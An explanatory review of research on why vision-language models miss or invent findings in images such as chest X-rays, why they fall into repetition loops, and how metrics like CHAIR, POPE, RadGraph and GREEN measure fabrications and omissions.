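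A probe on MedGemma 1.5 4B's fixed encoder classified 70% of the children's X-rays correctly, while training the encoder itself raised the score to 85%. For another medical model, the scores were 75% and 88%. The X-rays clearly contained information that the original encoders hadn't made available to the probe. Both models had medical training, so an encoder trained only on web images would probably have at least as much trouble.

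### A collapsed lung that the model never reports

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five open models on 6,048 yes/no questions about findings on chest X-rays, half of them about findings that were present according to the dataset's labels. One of the five, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, denied a collapsed lung in all 432 X-rays labelled with one. In its explanations, it sometimes described the sign of a collapsed lung in correct detail and then denied that the sign was visible, so it seems to have known the term.

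Neither image size nor model size explains the failure. With full-resolution images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still found none of 100 cases, and the 72-billion-parameter version found only 19 of the 432. The 7B model reported 40% of infiltrations (hazy patches in the lung) and 29% of enlarged hearts, so it was not answering "no" to everything.

Kale and Bajwa then trained a probe on the model's last layer to separate X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. The probe scored 0.545 on the original images, where 0.5 again means chance. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already received a chest drain. Without those patients, the score fell to 0.421, which suggests that the probe had partly learned to recognise drains. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, the probe scored 0.716. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the collapsed lung is "represented internally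 but suppressed at the output".

That is only part of the explanation, because Qwen2.5-VL's internal signal was also weak. On the second dataset, the probe scored 0.716 for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.851 for Lingshu, a medical model made from it, and 0.891 for MedGemma. Even 0.716 may overstate what Qwen2.5-VL had encoded about the lung itself, because the outlines confirm that a lung had collapsed but don't rule out a drain in the same picture.

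Making the model more willing to answer "yes" wouldn't have solved the problem. On the original dataset, its relative preference for "yes" over "no" scored only 0.586 at separating X-rays that showed a collapsed lung from those that didn't. Any threshold low enough to catch most collapsed lungs would also have flagged a large share of the other X-rays.

Probes can also overstate a model's knowledge. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) trained probes on up to 1,000 labelled medical questions. On pathology questions, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's written answers were 57% accurate, while the probe reached 86%. But a probe can learn patterns in the questions as well as the images. With every image replaced by a black one, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 68% of the questions correctly in each of two radiology sets. With the real images, it scored 75% and 84%, so most of its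 accuracy on those sets was available without them. The black-image test didn't cover the pathology questions, so the large gap there is weaker evidence of hidden visual knowledge than it appears.

### When the missing piece is a fact

Some questions require knowledge that isn't visible in the image, such as where an insect comes from. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions of this kind about photographs of plants, animals, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. They excluded any question that a model could answer from a blank image.

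For each question, the researchers first checked whether the model recognised the subject. It had to accept the correct name and reject three others from the same broad group. If the model passed this check but had answered the original question wrong, they asked the question again with the name included. A correct answer this time meant that the model knew the fact but hadn't retrieved it when only the picture identified the subject.

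For plants and animals, the models failed to recognise the subject in 6% to 26% of cases. In another 13% to 21%, they answered correctly only after being given the name. In the largest group, 51% to 64%, they answered incorrectly even when given the name.

Better vision wouldn't fix most of those errors, although the recognition check was fairly easy. A model might accept "pale tussock moth" and reject three random insects without being able to tell that moth from a close relative. Missing facts are also less likely to explain errors in a basic X-ray description, which mainly requires the model to name what is visible. They matter more when a user asks for a diagnosis or treatment.

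### Rare concepts in the training data

If a model sees few examples of a concept, it has little opportunity to connect the concept's appearance with its name. For *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, researchers counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in both the image and the caption of training pairs. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models: 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For a concept that appears $f$ times, performance followed roughly

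$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points. To give an invented example, if $b$ is 10 percentage points, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times as many examples.

Models still did better on more common concepts when the researchers retrained them without the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. Performance fell, but the remaining advantage suggests that near-copies of test images are not the only reason models do better on common concepts. The same relationship between frequency and performance appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

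More web data of the same kind would probably leave the same subjects rare, because concept frequencies were strongly correlated across datasets with very different sizes and filtering methods. On a test of 290 rare concepts, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, although the gap was narrower for larger models. One of the 17 classification datasets behind the main result contained satellite images, but none was medical, so applying the formula to X-rays is an extrapolation.

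Zhang, Unell and colleagues found a similar pattern in a chat model. LLaVA-1.5 correctly named 82.7% of images from ImageNet categories that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but 3.0% of images from categories that appeared fewer than 10 times.

The rare categories don't seem to have been harder to recognise, because the accuracy of LLaVA's encoder across the same categories showed no correlation with these counts. The pattern also disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on ImageNet. This suggests that the model mainly lacked training in connecting images with names. Captions can also provide this training. Fine-tuning on captions that included the name of a car model raised accuracy on cars from 0% to 85%, while fine-tuning on direct questions and answers raised it to 90%.

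*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) also found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the training data. Showing a CLIP-type model rare concepts more often improved its accuracy on them, even with half as many training samples in total, and barely reduced its accuracy on common concepts. Because this experiment changed the frequency directly, it is better evidence than a correlation that frequency affects accuracy.

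The complication is that combinations matter too. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of concepts appear together, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the probability that concepts $a$ and $b$ appear together. The PMI is positive if they do so more often than chance would predict. In the paper, PMI correlated with accuracy, including in larger multimodal models built on CLIP. A model may therefore recognise two findings separately and still have trouble with an X-ray that shows both, if they rarely appear together.

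### When the text outweighs the image

Co-occurrence can also lead a model to add something that usually belongs in a scene. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with a benchmark called HalluScope, which contains two sets of 3,000 everyday photographs and four questions about each. For a photograph of a baseball game, the first three questions might ask about a bat that is present, a statue that is absent, and a cap that is absent but would fit the scene. The fourth assumes that the cap is there and asks which logo is on it. The researchers chose plausible objects such as the cap by their PMI with the objects in the picture.

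These are the results for two models on one of the sets. For the last question, an answer counts as correct if it rejects the false premise.

| Question | Qwen2-VL-7B, correct (%) | Molmo-7B-D, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bat (present) there? | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Is the statue (absent, unrelated) there? | 97.9 | 85.6 |
| Is the cap (absent, plausible) there? | 86.8 | 61.2 |
| Which logo is on the cap (absent, assumed present)? | 59.3 | 29.1 |

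Khayatan and colleagues argue that the models' vision is good enough, given their scores on the bat and statue questions, and that expectations from text cause most of the errors. Some of the drop in scores from statue to cap may instead come from labelling errors, because software labelled which objects were absent and is more likely to have missed a real cap at a baseball game than a real statue.

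That problem can't explain the further drop between the last two questions, because they concern the same photograph and the same missing object and differ only in wording. A model may have enough evidence that the cap is missing and still answer the question as asked, because its training rewarded helpful answers more often than objections.

Models can also fail to respond to changes in an image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the correct answer changed, and many models gave the same answer as before. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) improved accuracy without further training by highlighting the image regions that a model's deeper layers had already picked out as evidence. The models had evidently found useful evidence but given it too little weight.

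*HalluScope* uses only everyday photographs, which general models handle well. Models probably rely more on their expectations with specialised images, where the visual evidence is weaker and less likely to correct a wrong expectation. In *HalluCXR*, models tend to invent common findings and miss rare ones, which fits this explanation.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

A short calculation shows how one weakness can produce both inventions and omissions. It is an illustration, not a measured model of what happens inside a neural network. Let $F$ be a finding and $E$ the visual evidence. Bayes' rule states that

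$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of the finding before anyone looks at the image, and the second is the strength of the evidence. A strength of 3 to 1 means images like this one are three times as common among patients with the finding as among patients without it.

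Suppose a model reports any finding whose probability is above 0.5, though scoring that rewards guessing could lower this threshold. A common finding with a prior probability of 0.30 has prior odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Evidence that favours the finding by 3 to 1 raises the odds to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, so the model reports it. A rare finding with a prior probability of 0.02 has prior odds of about 0.02. The same evidence raises its probability only to 0.06, so the model leaves it out.

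| Prior probability | Visual evidence | Probability afterwards | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 to 1 for | 0.56 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 3 to 1 for | 0.06 | No |
| 0.02 | 100 to 1 for | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 3 to 1 against | 0.75 | Yes |

When the model reports the common finding on evidence this weak, it will be wrong 44% of the time, even if its prior is exactly right. It will also miss every case of the rare finding that comes with the same evidence. The model will report the rare finding only if the evidence favours it by more than 49 to 1, and a faint line on an X-ray may not provide that once the encoder has compressed the image.

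The last row represents a leading question. If the wording makes a finding seem 90% likely, the model reports the finding even though the image is evidence against it.

A prior can also come from the wrong population. Suppose the common finding appears in 30% of the training reports, which come from a hospital, but in only 5% of patients at a local clinic. A model that keeps the hospital's prior will still report the finding when the evidence favours it by 3 to 1. At the clinic, the true probability given that evidence is 0.14, so about 86% of those reports will be false.

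Fine-tuning on the clinic's records could correct the prior and remove many of these invented details without improving the model's vision. It would not help the model find the rare cases, because that requires stronger visual evidence.

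## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves?

Models get stuck in loops because each new word depends on the text they have already written, as well as on the image. Poor perception of the image can explain why a model invents a finding, but not why it writes the same sentence two hundred times.

### How one repeated sentence becomes a loop

If a model has written "Small left effusion." and starts its next sentence with "Small left", the word "effusion" is even more likely than it was the first time, because the earlier text contains an example of what follows those two words. Reusing earlier text is often the right choice, since names and set phrases recur in ordinary documents.

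In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how strong this effect becomes. They trained a 750-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, gave it one sentence repeated 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words.

When a sentence appeared for the second time, more than 90% of its tokens had a higher probability than the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Even the random words showed this pattern, but it was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. Xu and colleagues call this rise in probability the self-reinforcement effect.

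The effect does most harm with greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token:

$$y_i = \arg\max_{w} \; p(w \mid v, q, y_{<i})$$

Greedy decoding tends to produce likely sentences, which reinforce themselves most when repeated. If the model writes one twice, a third copy becomes even more likely. Once the copied token is the most likely choice at every position, the model repeats the sentence until it reaches the length limit or the end marker becomes the most likely token.

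Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so a less likely token sometimes appears and the model can leave a repetition loop. If the repeated sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each copied token probability $r$, sampling reproduces the whole sentence with probability $r^{10}$.

| Probability of each copied token | Greedy decoding | Chance that sampling copies the whole sentence |
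|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Always copies it | 3% |
| 0.90 | Always copies it | 35% |
| 0.99 | Always copies it | 90% |

Self-reinforcement raises $r$ with each copy, so sampling has its best chance of escape in the first few rounds.

The model can't have learned these loops directly from Wikipedia, where only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. It seems to have learned to reuse words and short phrases, and then to do the same with whole sentences. Xu and colleagues weakened this tendency with further training on artificially repeated sentences. If $p_n$ is a token's probability in the $n$th copy, the training minimised

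$$-\log\left(1 - \left|\,p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

which is lowest when $p_n = \lambda p_{n-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, the model learns to halve the probability with every copy. The trained model repeated itself much less and was no worse at predicting ordinary text. Results like this are a reason to agree with *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on document transcription, that decoding is only part of the problem.

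### Repetition in the training data

People seldom repeat whole sentences in writing, but they do repeat words and phrases. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested whether training on this ordinary repetition makes models loop. They measured repetition mainly by the share of two-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text. They divided each of five collections, including Wikipedia articles, legal texts and biomedical papers, into six parts from least to most repetitive, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part.

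In all five collections, the models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text. Their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

The most repetitive texts may also differ in other ways, such as containing more lists. Li and colleagues therefore also trained models on complete collections while randomly hiding repeated word sequences from the models' attention. These models repeated themselves far less, which suggests that the repetition in the training text was itself responsible.

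Fine-tuning can increase or reduce repetition. Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca (a general set of instructions and answers), on a set they built from Wikipedia, and on both together.

| Fine-tuning data | Repetition in the data (%) | Repetition in the model's output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia set | 9.7 | 41.6 |
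| Wikipedia set | 10.3 | 54.1 |

Alpaca and the Wikipedia set also differ in subject and style, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. Still, the last row shows that fine-tuning can make a model more repetitive. Using a larger model only partly solves the problem. In the OPT family of language models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and much more slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a lot.

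Radiology reports contain many formulaic phrases. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) found an internal feature in a medical vision-language model that is tied to a stock list of negations ("No pleural effusions. No pneumonia."). The model adds this list near the end of a report whatever the image shows. This is template output, like the generic text Wang and Li counted in *HalluCXR*, not a loop. But if the results for Wikipedia and Alpaca carry over, fine-tuning on many such reports could make loops more common.

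### Weaker models repeat, stronger models fabricate

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, propose that loops and fabrications are both fallback behaviours that appear when a model lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. They tested this with four sets of questions on which a model was sure to run out of knowledge.

| Set | Example of a task | Why the model becomes uncertain |
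|---|---|---|
| 95 trivia questions | List 25 colours in the Olympic rings | There are only five |
| 125 biographies | Write about a given person | Some of the people are obscure |
| 100 questions with answers from Wikipedia | List 25 manga by Ryoichi Ikegami | The list requires many uncommon facts |
| Versions with invented names | List 25 manga by Haru Tanemura | No such artist exists |

The researchers split each answer into separate facts. They labelled the first appearance of a fact as correct or hallucinated, and every later appearance as a repetition. If a model listed the Olympic colours as "blue, yellow, purple, blue", the answer would count as two correct facts, one hallucination and one repetition. For lists, they compared the items with known answers. For biographies, they used ChatGPT 3.5 to check each fact against Wikipedia, which probably introduced some errors.

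These tests covered models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, mostly with greedy decoding. Pythia allows the cleanest comparison of model sizes because all eight sizes had the same training data. The smallest Pythia models named few correct items and then repeated them. Larger ones named more correct items and repeated themselves less, but also made up more items.

The questions about invented people had no correct answers, so the ideal response was to decline, but no Pythia model did. The share of hallucinated items rose from about 15% in models with fewer than one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while the share of repetitions fell.

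Longer training had the same effect as greater size. Early in training, after 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mainly repeated itself. With more training, it gave more correct facts and more false ones. Instruction tuning also shifted models from repetition towards hallucination. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception, because it often stopped early or changed the subject after tuning.

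Asking for 25 items forces a model to continue after the true answers have run out, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed the number from the trivia prompts. From smaller to larger Pythia models, average repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Telling models to list only facts they were sure of didn't help much either, and nearly all the instruction-tuned models hallucinated more.

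The same order appeared within single answers. Pythia-12B almost always began with correct items, moved on to false ones and ended by repeating itself. Ivgi and colleagues found that this pattern was very unlikely to come from random ordering, for every combination of model and question set they tested.

Part of that order follows from how the items are labelled, however. The first item in a list can't be a repetition, and after naming all five Olympic colours a model can only repeat itself or say something false. The shift from false items to repeated ones is more informative, because a model could in principle keep listing new incorrect colours.

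The comparison across model sizes matters more for fine-tuning. If domain training makes a model stronger without supplying every fact it needs, the model may stop looping and fabricate instead. A lower loop rate alone therefore does not show that the model has become more reliable.

### Why random sampling replaces loops with fabrications

Developers often try to prevent loops by raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen. Ivgi and colleagues sampled five answers to each trivia question from Pythia-12B at several temperatures. Higher temperatures reduced repetition but produced more hallucinations and fewer correct answers. They got the same result with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value $p$.

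Sampling can prevent a repeat without making the answer correct. When a model lists the colours of the Olympic rings, its most likely next item after all five may be "blue" again. Sampling can produce "purple" instead, but this is also wrong because there is no sixth colour. Sampling may also skip a correct item that greedy decoding would have included. If the first token of that item has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling misses it 49% of the time.

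Breaking a repetition loop is likely to lead to fabrication only when the model has nothing true left to write or can't read what comes next. If a model starts repeating itself halfway down a clearly printed page, it still has text to transcribe, so breaking the loop may let it continue correctly.

Ivgi and colleagues tested text-only models on remembered facts, so applying their findings to images is an inference. It is plausible because a vision-language model also writes one token at a time and may run out of things it can reliably identify. But unlike a trivia prompt, which supplies almost no information, an image supplies information throughout the answer.

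The limited evidence from images is mixed. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared greedy decoding with top-p sampling on descriptions of 500 everyday photographs. The scores below are the share of captions that mention at least one invented object, so lower is better.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 54.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 32.6 |
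| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| Shikra | 55.8 | 55.6 |

Sampling clearly increased hallucination in only one of the four models. This doesn't refute the trade-off, because Huang and colleagues didn't count how many greedy captions had looped. If few had, sampling had few loops to turn into fabrications.

### Loops on unfamiliar documents

Document transcription provides direct evidence that unfamiliar images cause loops. In *Nougat*, Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues (2023) describe a Meta model that converts images of pages into formatted text. They trained it on 8.2 million pages, mostly from research papers and nearly all in English, and ran it with greedy decoding. The model looped on 1.5% of test pages, and more often on documents outside its domain. On pages in non-Latin scripts, it looped immediately.

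In the simplest loops, the model repeated its last sentence or paragraph. It sometimes alternated between two sentences, changing a few words. In reference lists, it sometimes counted its own repetitions, which makes a loop harder for software to detect.

Blecher and colleagues noticed that loops usually followed a mistake. On a page from an old textbook, one loop began after the model wrote a comma instead of a full stop. A likely reason is that the model always continues from a correct transcription in ordinary training, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own errors, which it has to do in use.

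The researchers tested a remedy based on this idea by replacing random tokens in the correct text with other tokens during training, so that the model learned to carry on after a wrong one. This reduced the number of failed out-of-domain pages by 32%, and they saw no loss of accuracy.

Unfamiliar pages may therefore cause loops indirectly, because the model misreads more characters and each misreading can start a loop. If so, domain fine-tuning could reduce loops by reducing errors, even without training specifically against repetition.

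But Blecher and colleagues don't give a loop rate for out-of-domain documents, or say how many pages failed before and after the change. Old scans can be harder to read because of their poor quality as well as their unfamiliar content. *Nougat* is also a small model built for research papers, so a general model trained on millions of varied documents will probably loop on different pages, and perhaps on fewer.

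### Loops in descriptions of images and video

Measurements of loops in image descriptions and medical reports are scarce, even in 2025 and 2026. In radiology, *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* found that an internal feature tied to repetition loops was active in only 43 of 9,951 studies (0.4%), with 87% of its activity in the second half of the report. This suggests that loops were rare and occurred late, but the paper measured the feature's activity, not how many reports looped. The model also had medical training, so the result is weak evidence about general models.

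There are individual reports of leading commercial models getting stuck in loops, but few measurements of how often this happens. *LZ Penalty* (2025) describes loops as uncommon in services built on such models and documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the coding tool Cursor, which did not involve an unfamiliar image.

The most detailed recent measurements come from everyday videos. In *VideoSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to describe 10,000 clips, using greedy decoding. They counted a description as repetitive if any five-token sequence appeared more than once. The share of repetitive descriptions ranged from 3% to 91%, depending on the model and the number of frames. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest Qwen model in the test, it was 8% to 13%.

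These rates include more than loops. A description that mentions "the man in the red shirt" twice could count as repetitive and still be readable. Most cases were moderate, and output that ran to the length limit came mainly from the worst models, such as ShareGPT4Video and Molmo2-8B.

Cao and colleagues also replaced the videos with uninformative images, including random noise. If visual uncertainty were enough to cause repetition, the noise should have produced a lot of it. This table gives the percentage of repetitive descriptions on a subset of 800 videos.

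| Model | Black frames | Random noise | One still frame repeated | 16 real frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained only on video | 11 | 0 | 30 | 68 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 0 | 0 | 12 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0 | 2 | 27 | 63 |

Noise caused almost no repetition, perhaps because it gives a model little to describe. Real frames caused the most, and the repeated phrases usually referred again to the same people, objects or scenes. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about the videos roughly as accurately when their descriptions were repetitive. LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy was 86.6% or 83.6%, depending on whether its description of the same clip was repetitive. For the version trained only on video, the two figures were almost identical.

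This counts against any simple claim that models loop because they can't understand an image. But unlike noise, an unfamiliar X-ray contains many shapes that a model may try to describe, and a model that misreads them could still fall into a loop the way *Nougat* did.

The training data explains some of the repetition. In 20,000 captions from one video collection, the phrase "continues to" appeared 41,688 times, and it was also common in the models' repetitive output. But the most repetitive captions didn't always produce the most repetitive model. Molmo2-8B repeated itself often even though one of its caption sets was the least repetitive of the six that Cao and colleagues examined.

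Sampling did little to help ShareGPT4Video, but a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, cut the share of repetitive descriptions from 82% to 27% when set to 1.2. On the LLaVA model trained only on video, a penalty of 1.3 cut the share from 61% to 10%, but a score for how well the descriptions matched the videos fell by 5.5%. This suggests a similar trade-off, though a weaker match isn't necessarily a fabrication.

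A strong penalty can also suppress repetition that belongs in the answer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, with a penalty of 1.30, one language model failed 22 of 30 attempts at the same programming task. Its code became more and more garbled until it reached the length limit. At 1.15, the code was unaffected. Tables and lists of normal findings also repeat words for good reason, so a penalty could damage a correct transcription or report.

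### Loops that have nothing to do with the domain

Some repetition comes from the software that runs a model. A diffusion-based language model starts with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. At each step, it predicts all the blanks at once and keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, until the text is complete. Recalculating the whole row at every step is slow, so developers use a cache, which reuses some results from earlier steps even though the text has since changed.

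*Context Tokens are Anchors* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the captions that one such model, LLaDA-V, wrote for 500 everyday photographs with and without a cache. The cache raised the share of captions with an immediately repeated token from 6.9% to 82.3%. The photographs and the model's weights stayed the same, so neither an unfamiliar domain nor a lack of training can explain the difference.

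*CoTA++* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, extended the test to three models and two kinds of cache, and found repetition in up to 99.6% of long responses. It traced the repetition to reusing cached results for the response. When LLaDA-V recalculated these results in full at every step, only 0.6% of captions contained a repeat. When it did so every seventh step and updated only a quarter of the positions at the steps in between, 96.8% did. Changing how often it recalculated its results for the image and the prompt made almost no difference.

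Changes to the decoding procedure alone reduced repetition to 17.0% or less across these models and caches. Fine-tuning on medical images would not make an outdated cache more accurate. Most of the models covered so far generate text from left to right and use an exact cache, so this fault doesn't apply to them. But if a model loops in a specialised domain, it is worth checking the software before collecting training data.

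Even in ordinary left-to-right models, identical loops can have different internal causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied small text-only Pythia models. They gave the models the beginnings of 16,000 human-written sentences and kept those that led to a loop (82% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model). They then produced the same loops by putting the repeated text in the prompt twice and letting the model copy it.

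The outputs were identical, but the models produced the natural and copied loops differently. In the natural loops, the model's confidence was high from the first repetition, and many attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) contributed. In the copied loops, confidence started low and rose sharply after the second repetition, and only a few heads contributed strongly. Two heads were active in both kinds of loop but became active later in the natural ones, which suggests that a loop can start in another way and then continue as copying.

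The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling. With $p$ below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, but the natural loops often switched to repeating different text. Once the prompt contained several copies of the text, the copied loops usually kept repeating the same words even at high $p$.

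## How can we tell whether a model has improved?

Fine-tuning can cut fabrications simply by making a model write less. Suppose an image shows five findings. A general model lists four of them and fabricates six more. After fine-tuning, it lists only two of them and fabricates one.

Precision is the share of listed findings that are real, and recall is the share of real findings that the model lists. If $TP$ is the number of real findings listed, $FP$ the number of fabrications and $FN$ the number of omissions, then

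$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

| | General model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings listed | 4 | 2 |
| Fabrications | 6 | 1 |
| Omissions | 1 | 3 |
| Fabricated share (1 − precision) | 60% | 33% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The tuned model is clearly better if we count only fabrications, but it misses three findings, while the general model misses one. The general model scores slightly higher on F1, even though it makes more errors in total (seven against four), because F1 also counts the real findings each model names.

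Which model is safer depends on how harmful each type of error is. If one omission is as harmful as $k$ fabrications, the general model's total harm is $6 + k$ and the tuned model's is $1 + 3k$, so the general model does less harm only if $k$ is above 2.5. A single score hides this weighting, so a comparison should report fabrications and omissions separately.

### Word overlap

The oldest measures compare a generated text with a reference written by a person. BLEU is based on the share of word sequences in the generated text that also appear in the reference, while ROUGE is mostly based on the share of word sequences in the reference that also appear in the generated text.

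Neither measures meaning. If the reference reads "There is no pneumothorax", the output "There is a pneumothorax" matches three of its four words but means the opposite. "No collapsed lung" is correct but matches only one. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software collection of metrics for radiology reports, describes this failure to recognise paraphrases as a main weakness of word overlap. A template report made of stock phrases can also match much of a reference without describing the patient.

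Training on an overlap score can make fabrication worse. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared models trained in the ordinary way with versions trained to maximise CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human captions. For the TopDown model, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but so did the share of captions with an invented object, from 8.4% to 13.6%. That share rose in three of the five models compared, stayed level in one and fell in one.

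### Counting objects in photographs

Rohrbach and colleagues also introduced CHAIR, which checks captions against a list of the objects in each photograph. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In the five-finding example, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ would fall from 60% to 33%, but $\text{CHAIR}_s$ would not change, because both texts contain at least one fabrication. Neither metric counts omissions, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of everyday object, so a medical version would need its own list of findings and synonyms.

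CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared the prompts "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The second prompt raised LLaVA's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 32.7% to 62.7% and lengthened its captions from an average of 64 words to 91. The wording also changed whether LLaVA or MultiModal-GPT had the better $\text{CHAIR}_i$. A fine-tuned model that has learned to write short reports could therefore improve its CHAIR score without recognising objects any more accurately.

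To avoid this, Li and colleagues created POPE, which asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The other half concern absent objects from three sets: random objects, objects that are common in the whole collection, and objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

POPE can also mislead, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" can get a respectable F1. MultiModal-GPT did this on the random set, where it had a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%, but its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. POPE therefore reports how often a model answers "yes" as well.

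By 2025, POPE had become too easy for good models. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected errors in POPE's labels, which changed the ranking of models, and found that many still answered more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly. *DASH* (2025) provides a harder set, built from images in which two strong models of the time had reported an object that wasn't there. Even so, *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, from November 2026, uses POPE and CHAIR to show that its method works, and tests it on two models from 2023.

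### Checking the facts in radiology reports

Radiology has measures that compare the medical content of reports instead of their wording. CheXbert labels which of 14 categories, mostly findings, a report mentions, and compares the labels for the generated and reference reports. RadGraph extracts anatomical terms, observations and the relations between them (such as "effusion" located at "left lung"), and calculates an F1 score for the overlap between the two reports. Both can match a fact that the reports word differently, but their accuracy depends on the program that extracts the facts, and they give a missed collapsed lung the same weight as any other error.

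GREEN uses a language model to match the findings in two reports and to count six types of error, including fabrications, omissions, and wrong locations or severities. *GREEN* (2024) defines the score as

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

or zero if nothing matches. If every error in the five-finding example is significant, the general model scores 4/11, or 0.36, and the tuned model 2/6, or 0.33. If four of the general model's six fabrications are trivial, its score rises to 4/7, or 0.57.

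Three recent comparisons with radiologists' judgements suggest that GREEN is the best of these measures, though none is close to perfect. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists compared 970 generated reports with the X-rays and judged whether each was clinically acceptable. Xu and colleagues had radiologists count errors in 624 generated texts. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) used 100 pairs of reports. In this table, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no agreement, and a negative number means that worse reports tended to score higher. The columns use different statistics, so numbers should only be compared within a column.

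| Metric | Acceptability (Kontogeorgis and colleagues) | Significant errors (Xu and colleagues) | Significant errors (*RadOT-Eval*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| RadGraph | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| CheXbert | −0.13 | −0.07 | 0.41 |

CheXbert did nearly as well as GREEN in one comparison but worse than chance in the other two, so a metric that agrees well with radiologists on one set of reports may not do so on another. *RadOT-Eval* also tested a rule that ignored the generated report and used only a count taken from the reference. For the total number of errors, this rule agreed with radiologists better than RadGraph did (0.47 against 0.29), presumably because models make more errors on long, complicated cases.

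The 0.70 for GREEN mostly reflects how well it separates easy cases from hard ones, because Kontogeorgis and colleagues first averaged the ten reports written for each patient's X-ray study. But comparing a tuned model with its base requires distinguishing between two reports on the same case. When Xu and colleagues tested this, GREEN's agreement was 0.20 and BLEU's was 0.15, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

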